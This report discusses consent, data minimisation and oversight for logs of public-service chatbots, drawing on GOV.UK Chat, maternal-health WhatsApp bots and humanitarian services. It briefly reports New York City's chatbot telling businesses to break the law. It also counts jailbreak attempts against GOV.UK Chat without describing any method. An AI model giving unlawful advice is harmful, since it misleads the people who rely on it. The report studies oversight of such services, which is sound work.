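# Meaningful consent for logging and reviewing conversations with public-service chatbots

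## What public-service chatbots record and what consent means

A public-service chatbot is a conversational program that a government, health service or aid agency uses to answer questions from the public. The organisation usually keeps a conversation log, which is the stored text or audio of the exchange, along with metadata, which is information about the conversation other than its content, such as phone number, time and location. Staff or software then check the logs for errors, harm or misuse, a process called oversight review. This raises a question of permission, because people who came for help with a benefit or a pregnancy may not know that anyone reads what they wrote.

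Leaving the logs unread also has risks. A non-profit organisation in Nigeria runs a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers. The chatbot regularly sent them an offer to talk to a medical professional, but WhatsApp delivers an organisation's free-form messages, such as this offer, only within 24 hours of the user's last message. In *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints*, Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues (2026) examined records of 98,607 messages to 3,696 mothers. The offer reached only 0.3% of mothers whose 24 hours had run out. Mothers who never received the offer had no reason to report a problem, so the fault could go unnoticed until someone checked the records.

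Wrong answers are harder to spot than undelivered ones. Journalists caught New York City's chatbot telling businesses to break the law, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports the mayor's decision to end it. Outsiders can find bad answers by questioning a chatbot themselves, but only the logs show who received one and might still act on it.

But the same logs are dangerous to hold. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) warned that aid agencies' chatbots can build up a "honeypot" of data about vulnerable people. The services described below suggest what that data might include.

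### The services and what people tell them

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, had a first prototype in July 2023 and started larger tests with a web pilot in 2024 (GDS, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). The chatbot officially launched in the government's phone app on 14 May 2026. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer from published guidance. It does not decide claims and has no access to anyone's benefit file. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users and that users opt in to the chatbot after signing in. Anyone who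 prefers not to use it can read the same guidance on the website, which matters a good deal for consent.

Health chatbots receive more intimate messages. MATRI, a maternal-health chatbot for India, works over WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. Before answering, it screens incoming messages for danger signs, which include mental-health crisis and domestic violence as well as bleeding and fever (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *MATRI*). The designers evidently expect women to write about such things.

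Aid agencies first adopted chatbots through messaging apps. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, began piloting a WhatsApp service in 2020, and it reached more than 280,000 users in 16 countries over four years, according to Anand's *Taking innovation global with two-way communications with refugees*. The best early study of the field, *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), was small. It was published by the IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. The Engine Room, a research organisation, interviewed 11 practitioners and collected five survey replies for it between October 2022 and February 2023, but spoke to nobody who had used a chatbot to get aid. Most of the bots in the study recognised keywords, some offered only menus, and a few used machine learning to handle freer conversation. That balance was shifting by 2024, when the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an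 aid organisation, was testing chatbots in four countries with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

The practitioners' accounts have dated less than the technology they used. One organisation set up a bot to counter COVID-19 misinformation and found people asking it for food. At another, people used the bot to report dangerous situations, a use it wasn't designed for. Two organisations in the IFRC study saw users volunteering more information than the service needed, so they chose menu buttons to prevent people from typing anything sensitive. This protects users effectively, but it also stops them from reporting danger in their own words.

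### One message, from phone to reader

Suppose an agency runs a phone-messaging line on benefits and maternal health, with 50,000 users and 200,000 conversations a month. Of these users, 30% (15,000 people) cannot read the written notice, 25% (12,500) share a phone, and 40% (20,000) have no other way to reach the service. These groups can overlap, so between 20,000 and 47,500 users face at least one of the three problems. One of these users writes that she is seven months pregnant, has had a bad headache for two days, and wants to know whether she can claim a benefit without her husband finding out.

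She writes her message on a phone that someone else may pick up. Marelli (2024), in *Mobile messaging apps*, a chapter of the Red Cross's data-protection handbook, points out that encryption protects a message in transit but not on the handset. Practitioners told The Engine Room about phones and SIM cards that many people share, and about abusive relatives who monitor messages. Her husband could be the first person to read her message, and the agency's privacy notice does not bind him.

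The messaging company may also keep a copy of the conversation. A personal WhatsApp chat is end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in it can read it, but many organisations connect through Cloud API, a service of WhatsApp's owner, Meta. According to Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, a page for developers, Cloud API decrypts the user's message and forwards it to the organisation. Meta manages the keys, keeps messages for up to 30 days, and commits to using them only on the organisation's instructions unless otherwise directed. WhatsApp tells users that it does not consider chats end-to-end encrypted when an organisation stores them with Meta, and it shows a blue system message in the chat. This message does not help someone who cannot read. Under Facebook's *Making It Easier to Manage Business Conversations on WhatsApp* (2020), chats that a third party handled for an organisation also did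 not get the end-to-end label, while chats that an organisation hosted itself did.

Metadata can be exposed even when the content of messages is protected. Marelli lists device and SIM identifiers, both parties' phone numbers, message size, location and internet address among the things an app company may obtain. He also cites a study of 1.5 million mobile-phone users in which four approximate points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. On the invented maternal-health line, anyone who saw that a phone number had sent messages every week for six months could guess why without reading them.

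There is often a vendor between the messaging company and the agency. UNHCR built its service with Turn.io, a small company, and later moved to another provider. The IRC's pilot used customer-service software from Zendesk. What a vendor's staff can see depends on the contract and the set-up. Practitioners in the IFRC study complained that users seldom learn what the companies involved do with the data.

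Then the agency's own software takes over, and here GOV.UK Chat has left the clearest public trail. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* transparency record, which describes the test version of October 2025, sets out the steps:

1. A filter checks the question for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
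2. The system writes an accepted question to a database.
3. The question goes to a Claude model on Amazon's cloud, inside an account that GDS controls. Anthropic, which trained the model, has no access to it.
4. A further model checks the draft answer, and the system stores the answer and the details of the model's responses.
5. GDS keeps all of this for 12 months and analyses it in Google's BigQuery, a tool for querying large datasets.

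The filter in step 1 catches card numbers because they follow a fixed pattern. The woman's headache, her pregnancy and her fear of her husband don't, so her message would pass through unchanged. A pattern filter therefore removes some identifying details but very little of the information that could harm the person. GDS admits in general terms that personal data the filter misses goes on to the model and into the system.

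Logs also differ in what they record besides the text of the conversation. GDS groups each user's conversations under a code taken from the sign-in. This is a form of pseudonymisation, which replaces names and numbers with codes so that linking data to a person requires further information. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Chatbot and Webchat* lists names, phone numbers, transcripts and a software-generated label marking the conversation as positive, neutral or negative. The Nigerian exports recorded each message's time, its type and whether it arrived. Those fields were enough to discover that the offer of a clinician was missing, without studying what any mother had asked.

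Finally, people read the conversations, either to reply to them or to check them. On the International Rescue Committee's (IRC) older Refugee.Info service, human moderators reply to messages, and the IRC's *Data and Privacy Policy* limits sharing among staff to those who need to know. Practitioners in the IFRC study scanned transcripts to see whether people had got what they needed, and some called this "double work". At the Government Digital Service (GDS), members of the AI team with special permission can open the stored conversations, and the system records each access. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that specialists from other departments have helped to assess the chatbot's outputs, so people outside the team may read conversations too. Some of the checking is automated. GDS runs monitoring software that flags problems for a person to look at, and in the MATRI project Google's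 Gemini Pro graded answers to 781 real questions from users. In the invented case, a dozen people and several companies' systems could handle one sentence about a husband before anyone decided whether the advice on the headache was safe.

### The five elements of informed consent

The idea that such handling needs permission, and that permission can be meaningless, took its modern form in medical research. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg trying doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first states that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". It requires that the subject have legal capacity, know and understand enough to make an informed decision, and be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice".

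The Belmont Report of 1979 grounded consent in respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. After the Tuskegee study was exposed, Congress had set up the commission that wrote the report. In that study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The report also gives an example of undue influence that applies uncomfortably well to public services: threatening to withdraw health services to which a person would otherwise be entitled.

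*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) sets out the five elements into which writers commonly divide informed consent. They apply to the invented line as follows.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Most adults have it most of the time, but a maternal-health line will also hear from fifteen-year-olds and from women in an emergency, who may lack it. Disclosure means telling people that the agency keeps the conversation, for how long, and who may read it. A written notice discloses nothing to the 15,000 users who cannot read it. Comprehension means that the user understood what she was told, and even fluent readers may not understand a notice.

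Consent is voluntary when no threat, dependence, or lack of an acceptable alternative forces it. The 20,000 users with no other route to the service are the hard case. Faden and Beauchamp would define voluntariness more narrowly, because in their theory only control by other people defeats autonomy, and a person with bad options may still choose freely among them. This view is reasonable for a surgeon, who did not cause the illness, but less convincing for an agency that designs the service and could open a second route or answer people without keeping the log.

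The last element is the expression of a decision, such as tapping a button or saying yes. When one of the 12,500 users who share their phones taps "I agree", the agency's system treats the next person to use the phone as having agreed too.

### Permission in fact and permission on paper

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, consent is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises someone to do something. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, regardless of what the person understood or intended. Either can occur without the other. A patient who signs a form without reading it has given institutionally valid consent without autonomously authorising anything. A fifteen-year-old who understands exactly what a chatbot's operator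 will do with her messages may autonomously authorise it, but the rules may still not count her agreement as consent.

Institutions need the second sense because no clerk or chatbot can inspect the states of mind of 50,000 people. Faden and Beauchamp accept this, and use the first sense to judge the rules. As a practical goal for logging, meaningful consent is close to their first sense. It is permission from someone who understands what matters about the logging and can refuse without serious loss.

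GOV.UK Chat is careful about consent, but gaps remain. Before asking a first question, the user sees three short screens, the third of which explains how the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses conversation data. The user must also accept GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) terms and conditions, which include a promise not to enter personal data. These steps satisfy the rules, but a user could still misunderstand what happens to deleted chats. GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says users can clear their chats and that this "will remove your previous messages". GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, written for the 2025 test, explains that clearing the history removes it from the device, while the servers keep the data for 12 months. Both statements can be true, but a user who had read only the first would reasonably believe that the conversation was gone, and her consent to the logging would be based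 on a mistake.

Humanitarian bots have often relied on much weaker consent. Several technologists and security experts told The Engine Room that a user may give "implicit consent" just by opening a conversation, having already accepted the messaging app's terms and without any further notice from the aid agency. One survey respondent's organisation had built a way to notify users and ask for their consent. Implicit consent is not an authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's terms, because people cannot intentionally authorise a practice they have never heard of.

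Asking for consent properly can be difficult. When UNHCR put a consent step at the start of its service in Indonesia, some users found it confusing and the platform too complicated, and the team replaced the step with buttons and more specific messages. Anand reports that this made the tool easier to use, which it probably did. Testing is needed to find out whether people then understood more about their data or just got past the step faster.

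Consent is only one possible legal basis, the ground on which data-protection law or an agency's own rules allow the use of personal data. GDS relies on consent for its users' data, while the IRC relies on its "legitimate interests" for Refugee.Info. An agency with another basis may not legally need consent, but what people understood and could refuse is still an open moral question.

### Service improvement or research

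None of these chatbots is a medical experiment, so the relevance of Nuremberg and Belmont needs an argument. The best argument is that in both research and public-service chatbots, a powerful organisation collects facts about people who depend on it, partly for the benefit of others. Research ethics is where people have thought hardest about what permission means under those conditions. The comparison is imperfect because a research subject can usually decline and keep her ordinary care, while a chatbot user who declines logging may lose the service. An agency that gives out health advice also has a duty to check it, which gives it a reason to read the logs with or without permission.

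The Belmont Report distinguishes by purpose between practice, which aims to help a particular patient or client, and research, which aims at generalisable knowledge. US federal rules for research on people still use the phrase "generalisable knowledge". They also count someone as a human subject only if the researcher interacts with them or handles private information that can identify them.

In Jha and colleagues' study, the partner organisations that run the WhatsApp platform randomly assigned its users to the new chatbot or the old one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University received only de-identified data, and the university's ethics board determined that their analysis was not human subjects research. That determination fits the federal definition, which does not depend on whether people know their data is being used. It therefore does not show whether the women whose 781 questions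 went into the evaluation knew of that use. A separate prospective trial of MATRI did go through ethics review, by two other bodies.

This division of labour has caused trouble before. In 2014 Facebook and Cornell University researchers published an experiment that had altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds. Cornell's review board had not reviewed the project because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes, and the journal's editor later published a note of concern about consent. In 2007, by contrast, US regulators held that a checklist programme which had sharply cut infections in Michigan's intensive-care units was research that should have had fuller ethics review, and possibly patients' consent. They let the work continue the following year after doctors protested that it was absurd to need permission to measure whether staff washed their hands.

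Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in *The Research-Treatment Distinction* (2013) that the boundary between research and treatment is a poor guide to which activities need ethical oversight. Routine practice can expose people to serious risk without review, while harmless data-gathering is held up because someone intends to publish the results. They proposed basing oversight on an activity's risks and burdens instead. One concern is that organisations judging their own risks will tend to find them small, whereas a rule based on purpose at least sends some projects to an outside board.

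For conversation logs I would expect the risk-based view to be the more useful, if an outsider checks the judgement.

On the invented line, it is clear that a nurse who reads yesterday's conversations for dangerous advice is running the service, while a university that receives a copy of the logs to write a paper is doing research. Research is a secondary use, which means any use of the log for a purpose other than answering the user or checking the service.

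The disputed cases fall between them. Suppose the agency sends half its users one wording of the advice on headaches in pregnancy and half another, then reads the logs to see which women went to a clinic. If it only wants to keep the better wording, many institutions would call this quality improvement. If it planned from the start to publish a general finding, the work would probably count as research under the federal definition. In both cases, the women get the same messages and face the same risk, and the staff read the same replies.

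## Deciding what oversight needs from the logs

An agency can review only what it has stored, so someone has to decide before the first message arrives which parts of each conversation to keep and for how long. The choice depends on the purpose of the review, which may require the full text of every conversation or none of the text.

### Five purposes and what each one needs

To measure how often the chatbot is wrong, a reviewer compares a random sample of answers with the official guidance and marks each one right or wrong. She needs the full text of the question as well as the answer, since advice about a benefit can be right for a mother of one and wrong for a mother of two. She doesn't need to know who asked. She also doesn't need many conversations. If 90% of answers are right, a random sample of 1,000 will usually put the figure within two percentage points of the truth. Once the reviewers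 have settled their disagreements, the agency can delete the text and keep the scores. The sample has to be random because one drawn from complaints would make the chatbot look worse than it is. Even then, if users who refuse logging differ from those who accept it, the figure won't describe everyone.

Rare serious failures are harder to find. Suppose that once in 10,000 conversations the invented line tells a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of late pregnancy, to rest and wait. A sample will probably miss this, so software has to scan every conversation for danger signs and pass the suspicious ones to a nurse. The nurse needs a code that leads back to a phone number, because she may have to call the woman that day. She needs the code only briefly, since a warning found after six months is too late to help the woman, but the agency will want to keep the record of a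 confirmed failure until it has fixed the cause.

If a woman complains that the chatbot told her she could not claim, the agency needs that conversation word for word and a way to find it, such as a reference number she can quote. Nobody knows in advance who will complain, so the agency has to keep everyone's transcripts until the complaint period ends. This is probably the best reason to keep full transcripts for more than a few weeks, and also a reason to make the complaint period short and definite. Users may have a copy on their own phones, but a woman who is afraid of her husband may well have deleted hers.

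Staff can find misuse by users, such as attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful answers, in the messages. To spot a pattern and block it, they need a code that links the messages from one account, but they seldom need a name. Misuse by staff shows up in the record of who opened which conversation. That record is mainly about employees, and the agency can keep it for years without storing any more of what users wrote.

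To show an auditor or a parliament that the service works, an agency mostly needs figures: conversations handled, error rates, failures found and how fast staff fixed them. It also needs a history of the system, including which model and which version of the guidance were in use on a given day. Of these records, only the file on a serious incident needs to include a user's words, although public-records law may require some agencies to keep more.

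For the invented line, the needs might work out as follows.

| Purpose | Text | Identity | Which conversations | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates | Full | None | Random sample of about 1,000 answers a month | 60 days, then scores only |
| Finding rare serious failures | Full | Code leading back to a phone number | All, scanned by software; nurses read the flagged ones | 30 days; confirmed failures until fixed |
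| Answering a complaint | Full | Reference number | All, but staff open only the one in dispute | 90 days, the period for complaints |
| Detecting misuse | Messages that a filter flags | Account code | Flagged ones only | 90 days, then counts |
| Proving accountability | None, except for serious incidents | None | Counts covering all | Several years |

An agency that builds one log for all five purposes will tend to take the largest entry in every column and store every word, under a phone number, for years. Separate stores with separate deletion dates avoid this. If the invented line kept everything for 12 months, as GDS does with GOV.UK Chat, a breach could expose 2.4 million conversations, compared with about 600,000 under a 90-day limit.

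### What reading the logs did for GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published unusually full figures on its own reviewing. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a test version of the app 2,670 questions over four weeks.

After the web pilot, staff scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs (about 4.5% of the questions asked) by hand, and studied 29 conversations in detail. After the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that fell within the chatbot's scope, about half of the total. Measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The marking was strict, and many of the answers that failed had dealt with only part of the question.

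GDS credits the 14-point rise in accuracy to its data scientists and to advances in the underlying AI models, without saying how much each contributed. It doesn't attribute the rise to reading people's conversations.

Users' conversations did help with some repairs. During the web pilot, staff noticed that some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. The team then enabled the chatbot to ask a clarifying question, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. A tester who knows how official guidance is worded might never have thought of those phrasings. In its account of the engineering, the Government Digital Service calls log analysis "central to identifying pain points". That analysis covers model outputs and failure cases as well as users' conversations.

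Much of the other work did not need members of the public. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the first three phases of testing were internal. Colleagues from across government tried to break the system, and experts scored its answers to find the best set of components. After that, a dozen outside users tried it, and then 1,000 did. Later the team compared search models, re-ranked GOV.UK pages to put current guidance first, and tested changes automatically against questions with known good answers.

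The Government Digital Service says some of its test sets pair example user questions with an ideal answer. If real users wrote those questions, the test set contains part of the log and can remain after the log is deleted. An agency can avoid this problem by having staff rewrite the questions or by giving the test set its own deletion date.

GDS also learned a lot by asking people directly. It ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, had 15 people keep diaries for a week, and invited 144 people to compare answers at different speeds. People who keep a diary for researchers know they are being studied, so getting their permission is far simpler than getting permission to log conversations.

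The two pilots recorded 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, meaning to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that its safety checks stopped them all. Counting such attempts requires users' messages, but software can do most of the screening, leaving staff to read the messages it flags. The 508 would not include any attempt that succeeded without anyone recognising it. GDS is more cautious in its transparency record, which says that outside security testers found the chatbot resilient overall but pointed out that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

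Outsiders can also test a chatbot without logs. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers from official sources. Within a day, Gounder (2026) had asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported its right and wrong answers in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. The ODI, a British data institute, has released CitizenQuery-UK, a public set of questions for testing how well language models answer citizens. An agency should learn what it can from tests like these before it argues that it must keep what users write.

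### What a clean sample can hide

Some failures will get past the tests, so it is natural to read a sample of real conversations. Suppose reviewers on the invented line pick 3,000 of the month's 200,000 conversations at random and find no serious harm.

Let *p* be the true share of harmful conversations. Each randomly chosen conversation has a 1 − *p* chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 3,000 are harmless is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. On this line, 0.1% is 200 conversations a month, so a sample with no harmful conversations is still consistent with 200 harmful ones a month.

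The pre-eclampsia fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, or 20 a month. The chance that a sample of 3,000 conversations contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. If reviewers drew a fresh sample every month, they would take nearly four months on average to find the fault, and it would occur nearly 80 times in the meantime. To have a 95% chance of catching it within one month, they would need to read about 30,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of reading a month, or about six full-time staff, and strangers would read ten times as many private conversations.

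These figures assume that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they spot only half of it, the upper bound doubles to 400 conversations a month. The figures also cover all conversations together, and the rate of harm may be higher in a small group. If 5% of conversations are in a minority language, the sample will contain about 150 of them. Even if reviewers find no serious harm in those 150, the rate for that group could still be as high as 2%. An agency that worries about such a group should sample more heavily from it.

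Scanning software that caught 80% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag 16 of the 20 pre-eclampsia cases each month, along with about 2,000 harmless conversations. The nurses would read a third fewer conversations than the reviewers did and would find 16 cases, whereas a random sample of 3,000 contains less than one on average. However, the software would process everyone's text and still miss four cases.

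Scripted tests can do better still if staff know which subjects to test. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 mentions a headache in late pregnancy and the chatbot mishandles a fifth of those, so the same fault still occurs in one conversation in 10,000. If staff put 20 test questions about such headaches to the chatbot, and each has that one-in-five chance of going wrong, they have a 99% chance of exposing the fault without using any user's words. Staff can use simple counts of the topics people raise to choose which subjects to test.

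Rare harm therefore justifies keeping the full text of conversations only if people or software search it. An agency that stores 2.4 million conversations for safety but reviews only 1.5% of them takes on all the risk of keeping the archive and gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Logs that EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires some logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot situations in which it may pose a risk and monitor how it runs. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for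 at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, such as face recognition, and it does not mention the words of a conversation. A high-risk chatbot could arguably comply without keeping a transcript, by recording times, software versions, errors and when a safety check blocked an answer. A regulator might ask for more if those entries were not detailed enough to trace a dangerous answer. But an agency that includes users' full messages in the automatic log may have to keep them for six months. Storing the text separately gives the agency more freedom to delete it.

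Many public-service chatbots will probably fall outside these duties. PLMJ's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, lists migration and essential public services and benefits among the sensitive areas in Annex III of the Act. For benefits, the category covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility or to grant, reduce or withdraw support. The boundary is still partly open. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. Freshfields, another law firm, reads them as treating AI as high-risk where it materially influences decisions about people, including their access to benefits, and notes that human involvement does not exempt a system. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes an exemption for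 support tasks, such as supplying references to the rules.

If the invented line served people in the EU, it would probably not be high-risk for explaining the general rules on maternity benefit, but it probably would be if it asked a woman about her income and then advised a caseworker to refuse her claim. A tool that screens messages for danger signs in pregnancy might also count as a medical device, and software of that kind can be high-risk under Annex I of the Act.

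None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and the delay covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles. The date for Annex I systems is 2 August 2028. The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, so a chatbot in the EU must normally make clear that it is a machine, but users can't learn from this whether their conversations are kept. Until the logging articles apply, an agency cannot cite them as its reason for storing more conversations.

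### An impact assessment, step by step

Where no law specifies what a log must contain, the agency has to justify the contents itself. It usually does this in an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the ways to reduce them, completed before any data is collected. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) explains that American federal agencies must carry one out before they build or buy a system that collects identifiable information. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the White House's guidance on AI did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges raised by GAO's experts. GDS completed a data-protection assessment in September 2025, the month before it published the record of its app test.

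The main text for aid agencies is *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates the UN's aid agencies and their partners. The IASC endorsed this second edition in spring 2023. OCHA, the UN's office for humanitarian coordination, has its own guidelines for putting the text into practice, which it agreed in October 2021 and updated in January 2025, according to the *Data Policy* page of its Centre for Humanitarian Data. The centre's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* reports that OCHA aligned the principles with the IASC's 2023 edition, explained how staff should comply with a 2024 UN privacy policy, and simplified the templates. The guidelines set a minimum standard for OCHA's own data and for activities it coordinates. The IASC's principles are not binding, and law and an organisation's own policies take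 precedence over them, but any service can follow the procedure.

The agency must first decide whether it needs an assessment. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Impact Assessments* (2020) calls for one if any of five conditions is met: laws require it, the organisation's own policies require it, the activity will handle sensitive data, the setting is sensitive (for example, because the people involved have little power), or the work will be systematic or large-scale. The invented line meets at least three. The team then needs people who between them know the law, the system and the place. The IASC would also involve the affected population where feasible.

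The IASC asks for a clearly defined purpose. "Oversight" is too vague, because almost any data could serve it. "To estimate each month, to within two percentage points, the share of answers that are wrong" is much better, because the team can work out when it has enough data. A strict assessor would probably find GDS's transparency record too loose, because it says staff analyse questions and answers to check quality "as well as other analyses" without specifying what those are.

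The data must then be necessary, meaning relevant, limited and proportionate to the purpose. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter of the Red Cross handbook, explains proportionality as taking the least intrusive measures available. Estimating an error rate, for example, does not require the phone number, location or type of handset.

The IASC works through a harder case, in which an organisation wants to scan refugees' irises so that only registered recipients collect household goods in a camp. The assessors conclude that the scans are justified because no less intrusive method available gives the same assurance of identity. Even so, the organisation cannot rely on consent as its basis for scanning, so it must set up a way to handle objections. It must also consider that the national authorities may one day demand the scans of everyone in the camp. The result depends heavily on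 how the organisation words its purpose, since a paper card might have been enough if the aim had been to get blankets to people who are cold.

The IASC counts data as sensitive if its disclosure would probably harm someone or damage an organisation's ability to do its work. The same item can be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, so the team has to rate each item for the place where the service runs. On the invented line, the text of messages rates high, and so does a phone number on its own. The software version rates low, and counts of questions by district usually do too, but a count of questions about abortion from a single village could expose the women there to harm without naming any of them. A standard data-protection assessment can miss this kind of group harm because it covers only personal data, so the IASC recommends a broader assessment.

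Next the team assesses risk by listing who could be hurt and how. A husband might pick up the phone, an employee might recognise a neighbour's story, or someone might break into a vendor's systems. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Responsibility and Accountability to Affected People in Humanitarian Action* (2023) adds the loss of trust between affected people and aid organisations, which on this line could mean that women stop asking questions. The list should also include the harm of not logging, such as dangerous advice that goes unnoticed.

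Assessors typically score each risk by multiplying the likelihood of the harm by its severity. This helps rank risks, but it can mislead by giving similar scores to a small chance that a woman's husband beats her and a near-certainty that thousands of users are mildly annoyed. The agency also gets much of the log's benefit while the woman bears the worst of the risk, which is a good reason to include people like her in the assessment.

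The Centre advises teams to agree on the possible outcomes before they see the results. If the harm is negligible, the work goes ahead. If the harm is unacceptable but can be reduced, the team redesigns the activity. If the team can't reduce it enough, the agency cancels the activity. The same choice applies to each item in a log. The invented agency might keep message text for the periods in the table, replace phone numbers with codes in the copy that reviewers see, and decide not to collect location or a label for the user's mood. It should record its reasons, set deletion dates, and list the events that will require a new assessment, such as a new vendor or a change of government.

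Not collecting data protects people in a way that later safeguards cannot match. In another of the IASC's examples, an armed faction demands lists of the people receiving aid. After an assessment, the aid organisations agree to share the personal data, with safeguards and a notice to the people concerned, to keep working in the region and avoid endangering their staff. That may have been the right choice, however uncomfortable, but the faction could only demand lists that the organisations had made.

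### Collecting data in case it is useful

Someone at the invented agency will eventually propose keeping more data. The line could store every voice message and every location indefinitely, in case they one day help to train a speech model or reveal a fault that nobody has thought of yet.

The proposal fails the first step of the assessment because it has no purpose, and the later steps depend on one. Without a purpose, the team cannot tell which data are necessary, how much would be enough, or when to delete them. It also has no definite benefit to weigh against the risk, which begins on the first day. The Communication Initiative, summarising a report on humanitarian data, writes, "Data should never be used simply because they can be". Training a speech model would in any case be a secondary use and would need its own purpose and assessment.

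People who make such proposals are right that nobody can list every failure in advance, and the missing offers of a clinician in Nigeria were discovered only because somebody had delivery records to check. But an agency can state "finding messages that never arrive" as a purpose beforehand, and that requires message types and delivery times, not what women wrote. For faults that nobody can foresee, the invented agency could let a few staff explore the full text during its first 30 days, and switch on extra logging for some weeks when something looks wrong. It will still miss some slow faults that only years of transcripts would have revealed, and it should record this limitation in the assessment alongside the risks it chose to avoid.

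## Deciding whether consent can justify the logging

An agency can use an impact assessment to identify which parts of a conversation it has good reason to keep, but it also needs a legal basis for keeping them. The user's consent may not provide one, because many people who use public-service chatbots cannot refuse without losing help they need. The rules for aid agencies and for governments both treat consent given under those conditions as doubtful.

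### When aid depends on saying yes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addresses this problem in the third chapter of its data-protection handbook, which recognises six legal bases. The examples in the table apply these bases to a chatbot line.

| Legal basis | Condition | Possible use on a chatbot line |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person understands the use and can refuse without loss | Giving a transcript to a university |
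| Vital interest | Someone's life, health, dignity or security depends on it | Tracing a woman who reported heavy bleeding |
| Public interest | The law gives the organisation the task | A benefits office checking its answers |
| Legitimate interest | The organisation's mission requires it, and the person's rights do not outweigh it | A charity checking its answers |
| Contract | A contract with the person requires it | Seldom any; this mostly covers staff and suppliers |
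| Legal obligation | A law compels it | Keeping records that a statute demands |

The ICRC describes consent as the most popular basis, but expects many aid organisations to be unable to rely on it for most of their data. They should choose another basis if the person is missing or unconscious, if fighting or logistics prevent staff from explaining, or if there are too many people to ask. The same applies if people's need leaves them no real choice, for instance because they have no alternative to the aid on offer.

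New technology can also rule out consent. The ICRC doubts that people can understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for them when their data pass through several companies in several countries. It prefers a basis under which the organisation weighs the risks. Users of a WhatsApp line that depends on Meta, a software vendor and an AI company may well be unable to judge the risks, even if they are all literate and well off.

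If someone refuses consent, staff should explain how this might affect the assistance she gets. But if the organisation could not help her without her consent, consent cannot be the legal basis for collecting her data, though another basis may allow it. The ICRC gives the example of an organisation that interviews households after a disaster to plan food and medical aid. These households have no genuine choice, so the organisation has to find another basis, tell them what it will do with their answers, and let them object.

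Organisations therefore owe people information and the right to object, whether or not they ask for consent. The ICRC suggests posters, group explanations and leaflets, and wants people to be able to object when their data is collected, if possible. Its right to object is weaker than a right to refuse, because the person has to give an "adequate justification" and the organisation can continue if the use is necessary on another basis. A woman who is afraid of her husband should not have to explain this to a stranger to keep her messages out of a review.

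Recording consent can create risks. Some aid organisations have asked people for a fingerprint just to prove that they agreed, and the ICRC advises against this because fingerprints are sensitive data. A phone line that stored a recording of each user saying "yes" would have a similar problem.

### European, British and Indian law

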